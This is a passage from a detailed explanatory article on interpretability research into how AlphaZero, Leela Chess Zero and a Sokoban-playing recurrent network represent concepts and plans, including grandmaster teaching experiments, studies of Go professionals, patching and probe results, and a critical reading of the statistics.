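The team represents a concept as a vector $\mathbf{v}$, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Like a linear probe, the vector gives every position a score. But instead of labels from people, the team uses AlphaZero's search tree. They take the line that the search preferred and a line that it rated lower or visited less, and solve

$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \geq \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \leq T$$

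Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ contains the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ contains those of the rejected line, and $T$ is the number of moves. The position on the preferred line has to score at least as high at every step. Minimising $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the weights, pushes most of them to zero. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros would solve the problem, so a working version also needs something like a minimum margin between the two scores.)

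Suppose a layer has three activations. After one move, their values on the preferred line minus their values on the rejected line are +0.2, −0.3 and 0. After two moves, the differences are +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2. The first activation is higher on the preferred line both times, so a vector with a positive weight on it and zeros elsewhere satisfies the constraints. A vector with a positive weight on only the second activation would fail after one move.

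The team reverses the inequality to find plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They skip pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since the search may have chosen between them more or less arbitrarily. They also add rejected lines that branch off from the preferred line after its first move or later, which gives more constraints on the same vector.

Even then, there are far fewer constraints than weights. A single position might supply a few dozen inequalities, while layer 19 has 16,384 activations, so some vector will almost always fit, even if the two lines do not differ meaningfully. The vector is only interesting if it also works in positions that were not used to find it.

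### Which concepts were worth teaching?

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the team started from positions in its games where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then searched for other positions in which the same vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They call these positions the concept's prototypes.

Their first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trains it to match the finished network's policy on some prototypes and tests it on the rest. For comparison, they train the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts that passed, 50 rounds of training on a small set of prototypes taught the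 student as much about the test positions as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Some of the benefit therefore came from prototypes being better training material in general, rather than from the specific concept. This may also explain the grandmasters' results.

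The second filter is for novelty. The team extracts a set of basic directions from the activations for human games, $\mathbf{u}_i^h$, and another from those for AlphaZero's games, $\mathbf{u}_i^a$. The novelty score measures how much better the second set can reproduce the concept:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

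The team kept a concept only if this score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score is weak evidence that an idea is new to people. Even a tiny positive score counts, and a vector derived from AlphaZero's games may fit those games better than human games simply because it came from them. Grandmasters may also know an idea that rarely appears in their games because their opponents prevent it.

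### One of the positions

In one position the team published, White is about to play move nine. The grandmaster who worked on it wanted to develop the bishop to e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black drives it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White seems to have gained nothing except that Black's pawn now stands on h6.

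Black castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's knight then jumps to g4. White takes the knight with a pawn, lets Black's bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up nine points for six. Chess players normally sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate. Here White goes on developing pieces instead, and has the better position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. According to Schut and colleagues, White would be lost if that pawn were still on its original square.

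A strong player can check this explanation of the bishop's detour on a board. It describes a plan rather than a property of one position, since the first move only makes sense given the queen sacrifice four moves later. But it explains only this position, and the concept is supposed to apply to others too.

### The test with four grandmasters

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. In the first phase, they tried to solve four positions per concept. In the second, they saw the same positions again with the lines AlphaZero's search selected. In the third, they tried to solve new positions for the same concepts. The team randomly assigned positions to the first and third phases and never named or described a concept. Each player saw 36 to 48 positions in total and wrote down their thoughts.

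An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, adds that a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This reduces the concern about lucky guesses, but it also means someone had to judge the players' reasoning.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
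| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper lists the last two changes as 16 and 6 points, but the counts give 17 and 9.) Together, the players solved 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

The players' comments were mostly appreciative. They called ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". They also described one position as "very complicated" and one idea as "hard to spot" even after the player had seen AlphaZero's solution.

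### What caused the improvement?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 positions, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The true average gain is then probably still above zero, but it could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 positions out of four.

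So the improvement is probably not just luck in how the team divided up the positions, but its cause is harder to determine. No grandmaster solved both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so we don't know how much the four players would have gained from practice with this kind of puzzle alone.

The paper acknowledges that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. It suggests that top players are less susceptible to this because they search for unobvious ideas anyway. I am not fully convinced. The first grandmaster got all 12 positions wrong and then saw the 12 solutions. Even a world champion could conclude from this that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles, and do better on the next 12 without having learned any particular concept.

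The team controlled for something similar in their experiments with networks by training some student networks on random positions. The same comparison would work with people: one group of grandmasters would study AlphaZero's lines for a concept, another would study its lines for equally surprising positions unrelated to the concept, and both would take the same test. The team has published all the positions from the human experiment, so other researchers could do much of this comparison without access to AlphaZero.

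### What did the players learn?

The grandmasters may have learned to apply some of the concepts on their own, although nobody described the concepts to them in words. Chess teachers often work this way too, by giving students a series of puzzles on one theme.

The theme, however, is difficult to state. The team's second published example of the queen-sacrifice concept starts with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice right next to White's own king. They describe the concept as using the opponent's tactical weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, which could apply to many good chess moves, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear what the two positions have in common. The player who studied this concept went from none of four positions to two of four, so the player may have learned something from the examples that the description leaves out. With only four positions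 in each phase, though, the improvement could easily be chance.

The team also interpreted the concept by fitting a graph of its relations to concepts that people have named. The graph linked it to space (control of squares) and to recapturing pieces. These links suggest that the plan tends to increase White's space and is more likely when White starts with little space. This is more specific than the verbal description, but no one would find the bishop's detour from it.

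AlphaZero's choices also suggest general differences from human play. In another position, most players would continue an attack on Black's weakened king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to start regrouping slowly on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The authors speculate that AlphaZero cares less about material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also note that, unlike people, it doesn't try to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

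Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one. Their method can only find concepts that correspond to a single direction with few nonzero weights. It also looks for one concept behind each plan, though a plan may combine several. If AlphaZero moved its bishop both to weaken Black's king and to gain space, one vector might mix the two ideas or capture only one of them. The players also had limited time and couldn't query the program. Schut and colleagues suggest letting people play their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it did not choose them.

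### What happened when Go players could question the programs

Professional Go players have been able to learn new strategies from Go programs since open ones appeared. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. They used Leela Zero to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice. If the program's move gives Black a 55% chance and the professional's gives 52%, the gap is three percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

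The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It fell markedly only after Leela Zero was released in October 2017, and almost all of the decrease was in the first 50 moves of the game. Shin and colleagues think this delay occurred because AlphaGo's published games contained only moves, while the open programs also displayed winning probabilities and predicted lines. Professionals who were doing military service and couldn't use the programs did not improve.

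This is good evidence that access to the programs helped, though soldiers presumably also had less time for Go. It is weaker evidence that the help came from the displayed reasoning, because players can also use an open program to analyze any position they like, which they can't do with a collection of AlphaGo's games. The players might have learned nearly as much from a program that showed only its best move, as long as they could use it on their own games.

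### Copied moves or better decisions?

A professional can improve by memorising a program's moves without understanding the reasons for them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to separate memorisation from understanding in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They had KataGo rate 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

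They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never recorded before. After 2016, players began making these novel moves earlier in the game. Previously, such moves had reduced a player's winning probability by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. After 2016, the difference fell to about 0.1 points because the novel moves improved nearly twice as much as other moves.

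Several results count against pure memorisation:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved as well.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left all known sequences, but moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves.
- The rise in novelty remained when the team added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, so players weren't simply repeating those games.

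Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. I agree, but their tests rule out less memorisation than they seem to, because Go players memorise local patterns as well as whole games. A position can be new as a whole and still contain a corner sequence that the player has studied with a program, including the best answer to a common mistake. A player may also have memorised a move that differs from KataGo's first choice, because it may be KataGo's second choice or another program's first.

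A player who relies on memorised corner sequences still has to decide which one suits the rest of the board. Choosing better would be a strategic improvement, but we can't tell from the average quality of moves how much of the gain came from better choices.

Other studies find both imitation and change. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined 749,190 moves and found that professionals improved most in the early game, while their moves became more like the program's. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly 70,000 games, found that professionals significantly changed which patterns they used for the first eight moves. Its subtitle refers to reduced diversity. Diversity can fall while novelty rises if more players start with the same few popular patterns and then leave known games soon afterwards.

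If players had absorbed a general strategy from the programs, we would expect them to play better in the middle of the game too. In the Korean data, moves 51 to 140 showed no clear improvement by March 2020, although this is where professionals lose the most compared with the program. Shin and colleagues suggest that these positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to find principles that carry over.

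## Does a chess network look ahead without a search?

Probes for concepts such as king safety don't show whether a network plans ahead. Since 2024, researchers have looked for future moves inside the network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela). They switch off the search, so any future moves they find must come from the network itself.

### A network with a place for every square

Leela's newer networks are transformers. The version in the first of these studies keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, much as a language model keeps one for each token (a word or part of a word). A square's initial list depends on what is on it and which other squares a piece could reach from it in one move. Fifteen layers then update the lists. In each layer, 24 components called attention heads move information between squares, and a small network processes each square's list separately. Each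 head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, which sets how much information one square takes from the other. Leela also adjusts these weights with a term it computes from the whole board.

The transformer design suits chess because attention can connect any two squares in one layer, and a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner. In the network of the Go program Leela Zero, a distant stone has no effect until several blocks later. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, argue that long-range interactions matter much more in chess than in Go. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the policy of the later transformer BT4 is 270 Elo points stronger than that of the project's best network of the older type.

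To score a move, the network uses the final lists of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). This gives researchers a natural place to look for a future move.

The policy plays well by itself. A bot that used only a Leela policy reached a rating above 2,600 in fast games on the chess website Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best players. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports that a transformer that learned from the judgements of the engine Stockfish reached 2,895 on the same site without a search. But playing strength doesn't prove that a network looks ahead. Leela's network learned from the search results of an earlier network, and it could have condensed them into rules of thumb about the current position.

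### Which positions the experiments use

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. They count each side's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the starting player's second. In their main example, White gives up a knight on g6 (the first move's target square), Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4 (the third move's target square).

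They wanted puzzles that are hard to solve by rules of thumb, so they discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's moves more than 10% probability. They also required Leela to give each of the player's moves at least 50%, and the small network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

### Three tests for the third move

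**Patching squares.** For each puzzle, the team made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the small network's, since a subtle change is more likely to matter through its consequences. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board. They measured the effect as the drop in the log odds of the correct move:

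$$\text{effect} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Here $p$ is the move's probability before patching and $p'$ its probability afterwards.

Patching the third move's target square in the tenth layer had an average effect of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. So in the example, the network's choice of the knight move depends heavily on information at h4, which the rook reaches only two moves later.

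One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this link has the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. Setting that one weight to zero had an effect of more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero at once had a much smaller effect. That is a striking result for changing one of about 1.5 million attention weights. In most puzzles, however, the effect of removing the link was smaller than 1.5, so the network must have other ways to use the third move.

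The team found a broader effect in heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. For example, 29 of the 360 heads mostly connect squares that are a rook's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, the team stopped these heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook's arrival but had less access to information about what the rook would do there. The team did the same for knights and bishops, using only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. The effect was at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Interfering with heads for other pieces, or with a random square, had little effect.

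**Reading the move with a probe.** Finally, the team trained a probe to find the third move's target square, given the first move's. It scores each square $y$ by comparing its activations, $\mathbf{h}_y$, with those of the first move's target square, $\mathbf{h}_{t_1}$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1}\right)$$

Training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$. On puzzles it had not seen, the probe found the right square 92% of the time after the twelfth layer. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe's accuracy must depend partly on what the chess network learned. It would also be useful to test this kind of probe on a trained network known not to look ahead, because such a network might still represent enough about threats and defenders for the probe to predict the third move.

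### What the choice of puzzles leaves open

Jenner and colleagues use solved puzzles because their methods require them to know which line to look for. If Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, so the researchers would not know which squares to patch.

This is a sensible way to test whether the network can look ahead, but it doesn't measure how often it does. A network that looked ahead only in sharp positions with one good continuation, and relied on rules of thumb everywhere else, could produce the same results. We also can't conclude that failures come from a lack of look-ahead, because the experiments include no failures. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* has since applied the same tests to puzzles whose correct solution the network finds partway through its computation and then discards.

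The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% in the original set. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles, where removing the attention link even did less damage than the control of removing the other 4,095 weights. The link may therefore be part of a mechanism for sacrifices rather than for look-ahead in general.

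People also disagree about what counts as looking ahead. The LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes that these results show an algorithm or a form of reasoning. The network might have learned in training to recognise a common mating pattern, in which a knight can land on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook can reach h4. It would then need information about h4, so patching h4 would hurt its play, and a probe might find the square too. But the network would not have calculated the consequences of the knight move step by step.

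The results from the piece-movement heads make a simple version of this explanation less likely, because what the piece could do from its new square also matters. They don't rule out a large collection of detailed patterns. Whether the network uses such patterns or a step-by-step procedure matters less for reading the plan in this position, since either way the activations at h4 identify the move that comes next and influence the choice of g6. It matters more for predicting the network's play in new positions, where a step-by-step procedure should work for combinations that training never included.

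### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, still counting turns by both sides. He sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square, because this strongly affects the results.

Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles. The effect was strong when the opponent captured on the target squares of both the first and third moves and the player then moved elsewhere. It was barely visible when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and in the puzzles Cruz probed, the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. He concludes that seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent, is close to the limit of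 the network's look-ahead.

A probe can find the target squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect in any group when they were distinct from the player's squares. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second move, which is the opponent's reply. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. A person who read only the moves with large patching effects would miss the opponent's half of the line.

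Cruz also found that the head with the important attention link carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It responds to much the same arrangement of target squares whether that arrangement occurs at the start of the line or two or four moves later. This suggests a mechanism that the network can reuse, which is some evidence that it hasn't just memorised positions. There are exceptions, and the head matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Cruz says he can't tell from his results whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns, and he suggests testing it on chess with slightly different rules.

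Jenner and colleagues studied only one line per puzzle. To find out whether the network represents alternatives, Cruz looked for positions with two good first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and a clear continuation. About 600 of some four million puzzles met all his conditions. When he patched the third move's target square in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

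So the network can represent parts of two lines at once. But the result doesn't show that it compares them step by step. The policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If the two moves start at 50% each and patching brings one down to 30%, the other rises to 70%, even if the network never compared the two lines.

### Following the reasons for a candidate move

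Jenner and Cruz knew which squares to examine because each puzzle came with its solution. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead traced the contributions to a given move through the whole of BT4, the stronger Leela network.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one may take part in several unrelated computations. The team therefore trained simpler replacements for the network's components. In every layer, one replacement approximates the attention heads and another the small network that processes each square. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. A feature might respond to an opposing knight or to squares that a bishop controls.

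Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responds to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features that stand in for the small networks averaged 4.15 and those for attention averaged 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. Most features were fairly simple, with an average complexity of 2.25 and 2.54, respectively, on the same scale. The replacements are imperfect, and in some layers they miss a considerable part of what the original component computes.

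To trace a move, the team removes one feature at a time from the network and measures how the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects and connect two if removing the earlier one substantially changes the later one. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

Their main example is a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4's policy gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn. This kind of miss is rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search. The full program would have little trouble here, because a single simulation of the queen move would show that it ends the game.

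The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, while Black's rook on f7 can't reach her past its own knight. The pathway contains features for both facts. When the team cut the information that three bishop features carry from d3 to h7, the probability of mate fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they copied a feature for the rook's defence onto h7, as if the rook did protect that square, it fell to 9.3%. (Subtracting the bishop features at double strength brought it down to 0.7%, but this goes beyond removing them.)

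A pawn that has nothing to do with the mate turned out to matter most. It stands on g2 and protects White's queen on h3. Removing it from the board, or only removing the feature that detects it, made the network choose the mate:

| White's move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
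| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues argue that the network overestimates how secure White's defence is. With the pawn in place, it treats the queen as safe and favours a cautious move. Without the pawn, it treats the queen as exposed and needing to move. The table is strong evidence that the pawn feature makes the network less likely to choose the mate, but the rest of their explanation has less support. Suppressing the feature they link to a protected queen raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with almost 62 for removing the pawn feature, so most of how the pawn affects the decision remains unexplained.

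The same method also recovers the knight sacrifice on g6. The pathway for this move includes one feature for the pawn that defends g6 and several for the rook's attack from h4. Another feature carries information about that attack back to g6. This account is more complete than that of the earlier experiments because it includes the defender as well as the next attacking move.

### Candidate moves in parallel

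A person comparing two moves often examines one and then the other, and what they learn about the first affects how long they spend on the second. Monte Carlo tree search similarly runs fewer simulations on moves that do badly. BT4's policy, however, has to score all legal moves in one pass through the network.

Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves in many positions. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. The last column below shows their averages as approximate counts.

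| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 7.1% | 13 |
| Top move leads by at least 80 percentage points | 1.6% | 3 |
| Top move leads by at most 20 percentage points | 8.4% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |

Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%, so the two moves do share some features, but not many. The features for one move also affect each other far more than they affect the other move's features. In the positions with a clear favourite, removing an earlier feature changed a later feature of the same move by 67% on average, but a later feature of the other move by only 1.8%.

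The network thus appears to compute the support for each move largely separately, then choose between moves by their final scores. Its output layer encourages this because each score comes from two squares, and the influential features are concentrated on those squares in the later layers. The separation isn't complete, since the pawn on g2 affects all three candidate moves. The comparison also covers only 100 features per move, while tens of thousands are active in any position, so the moves could still share many weaker influences.

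This limits how well we can explain why the network chose one move over another. In Monte Carlo tree search, we can see which replies lowered the value of the rejected move. The network's pathways give some reasons for each move, but there may be no further step that compares those reasons.

### A few moves in sharp positions

In the selected puzzles, Leela's network meets the definition of a plan for at least the third move, counting both sides' moves: that move is present in the activations and influences the current choice. The influence of future moves usually weakens by the fifth and nearly disappears by the seventh. These are short tactical plans, since a game with 40 moves by each side has 80 by this count. Without search, BT4 also does worse as the required line gets longer. It solves 97% of puzzles that take two moves by the player to mate, but 71% of those that take five.

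One of Lin and colleagues' cases comes closer to what chess players call strategy. In a complicated position, BT4 assigns a probability of 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. The features in its pathway suggest that the move opens a file for a rook, prepares a queen check and helps White develop a bishop. These are lasting reasons for the move, although the team had to interpret the features to identify them. The pathway covers only this decision, so it doesn't show whether the network's moves would still serve the same aims ten moves later.

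The network Jenner and Cruz studied receives only the current board, so it has to work out any plan again on every move. A strategy could still persist if each new position led the network back to the same aim, but researchers would have to track that aim through whole games to find out.

Chess puzzles are poorly suited to finding strategic plans because they need one clearly best line. In a quiet position, a player might improve a badly placed knight over several moves, in any of several orders, while the opponent has many reasonable replies. A probe then has no single third move to predict, and patching the network's activations at one square may have little effect because another route would serve the same purpose. It is easier to look for a plan that covers the whole task in Sokoban, which has no opponent.

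## Has a whole plan been read out of a trained agent?

A Sokoban level ends when every box stands on a target, so we can draw a complete plan for the boxes on the board, with an arrow on each square from which the player will push a box. Three studies have looked for such arrows inside the type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They recovered most of the boxes' routes, often dozens of moves ahead, whereas the chess network contains almost no trace of future moves by the seventh move ahead.

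### A level and the network that solves it

The player in Sokoban walks on floor squares and pushes a box by walking into it. This small level has one box:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | floor | floor | wall |
| 2 | floor | box | floor | wall |
| 3 | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| 4 | floor | floor | floor | target |

The solution is to push the box down twice, to b4, and then right twice, onto the target. Pushing it right from b2 would leave it stuck on c2, even though that square is closer to the target. Walls to the right of c2 and below it would stop the box from moving in those directions, and the player would have to stand where those walls are to push it left or up.

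The levels in the studies have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area surrounded by walls. The agent gets a reward for each box it places on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every move.

The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Before each move, it runs through all the layers three times, starting from the numbers kept from the previous move.

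Guez and colleagues measured how much extra computing time helped on harder levels, which a simpler agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. Giving the network up to ten extra steps before its first move raised its success rate by about 5%. The network also worked on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained with only four.

### Reading an arrow from each square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for two concepts on every square. One is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, and the other is the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Each is "never" if that push or step won't happen. In the small level, the correct values for the box concept are "down" at b2 and b3, "right" at b4 and c4, and "never" everywhere else.

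Each probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a single square, which is too little information for the probe to compute a route across the board by itself. The probes predicted both concepts far more accurately from the network than from the picture of the level, and adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores each arrow at the square it belongs to.

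The team then drew all the arrows after each round of computation and watched the plans form. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. A few rounds later, the arrows showed a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, the routes for two boxes led to the same target until one switched to a free target.

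These examples were selected from levels that the team designed to make plans easy to see. But when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the arrows also became more accurate, on average across 1,000 episodes. Routes even formed in levels with no player, though some later vanished.

### Changing the route

To test whether the arrows affect the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to a single square. They counted the change as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

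| Layer | Player takes the long route | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The team supplied only one arrow of the long route, and the network had to fill in the rest. This is good evidence that it builds its route from these arrows. However, the controls also succeeded in up to a third of cases, so just disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent take the long one. Also, the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

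### Fifty moves ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on a network they had trained for two billion steps. They used hard levels, which an agent can't solve by greedily pushing boxes to the nearest target. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of the pushes 50 moves before they happened. That is far ahead for this game, as the median solution in the training levels takes 30 moves.

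The figure counts only pushes that did happen. The team therefore used the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed pushes and is 100% for a perfect probe. It was 86.4% for the boxes' directions and 72.3% for the player's. The team left out the first five moves of each level, when the plan is still forming.

They also changed individual arrows. If $\mathbf{h}$ contains the network's activations at a square and $\mathbf{p}$ the probe's weights for a direction, the probe's score for that direction is $\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{p}$. The smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

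$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{p})$$

When the team also set the scores for the other directions to zero, the box moved in the new direction 49.3% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the network avoiding pushes that would leave a box stuck. This is plausible, but the 82.5% figure doesn't confirm it, because three independent attempts that each worked 49.3% of the time would succeed at least once in 87% of cases.

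Changing the player's arrows worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% with three attempts. These rates are much lower than those in the table above, but Bush and colleagues used simple levels and blocked the whole short route, while this test changed single steps in difficult levels. Player arrows probably also matter less when a box is about to move, because the box's route then determines where the player has to go.

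### Pacing to gain computing time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on levels of medium difficulty, most of which began in the first five moves.

On the hard levels, the F1 score of the plan was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the same point in levels without a cycle. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per move during cycles and by 0.60 otherwise. This fits the idea that the agent paces while its plan is unfinished, but the score could also rise faster during cycles because a poor plan has more room to improve.

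In a more direct test, the team gave the network six extra steps of computing time before its first move, and about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with waits of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves. Most of the cycles therefore seem to serve only to gain computing time.

The extra time mainly prevents early mistakes. The agent solved 6.9% of all the medium levels only with six waiting steps, and 2.2% only without them. In the levels it solved only after waiting, the agent without extra time put its first box on a target about four moves too early.

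### How the network builds a route

These probes show which arrows the network contains, but not how it computes them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and found that many can be read without a probe. Twenty channels each represent pushing a box in one direction. A high number at b2 in a "down" channel means that a box on b2 will go down. Ten more do the same for the player's steps, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 "path channels".

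Several channels represent each direction, partly because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. In that case, a short-term channel holds the push that comes within about ten moves, and a long-term channel holds the later one. Once the first push is over, a short-term channel takes over the later one.

The network updates its channels with kernels, which are small tables of weights. Each kernel computes a square's new value from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours, so one update can carry information only one square in any direction. The kernels build a route in roughly these steps:

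1. Kernels that act on the picture of the level put positive values on and around the boxes and targets. These are the first pieces of possible routes.
2. Other kernels extend each piece by a square, forward from a box or backward from a target. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values. These stop a route from growing into a wall, and the same kernels that extend routes carry the negative values back along them.
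4. Where several directions compete on a square, each one suppresses the others, and the strongest remains. The long-term channels are exempt, so later pushes survive.
5. The player's channels copy the boxes' routes, shifted by one square, because the player has to stand behind a box to push it. Separate channels then pick out the next step.

### The small level by hand

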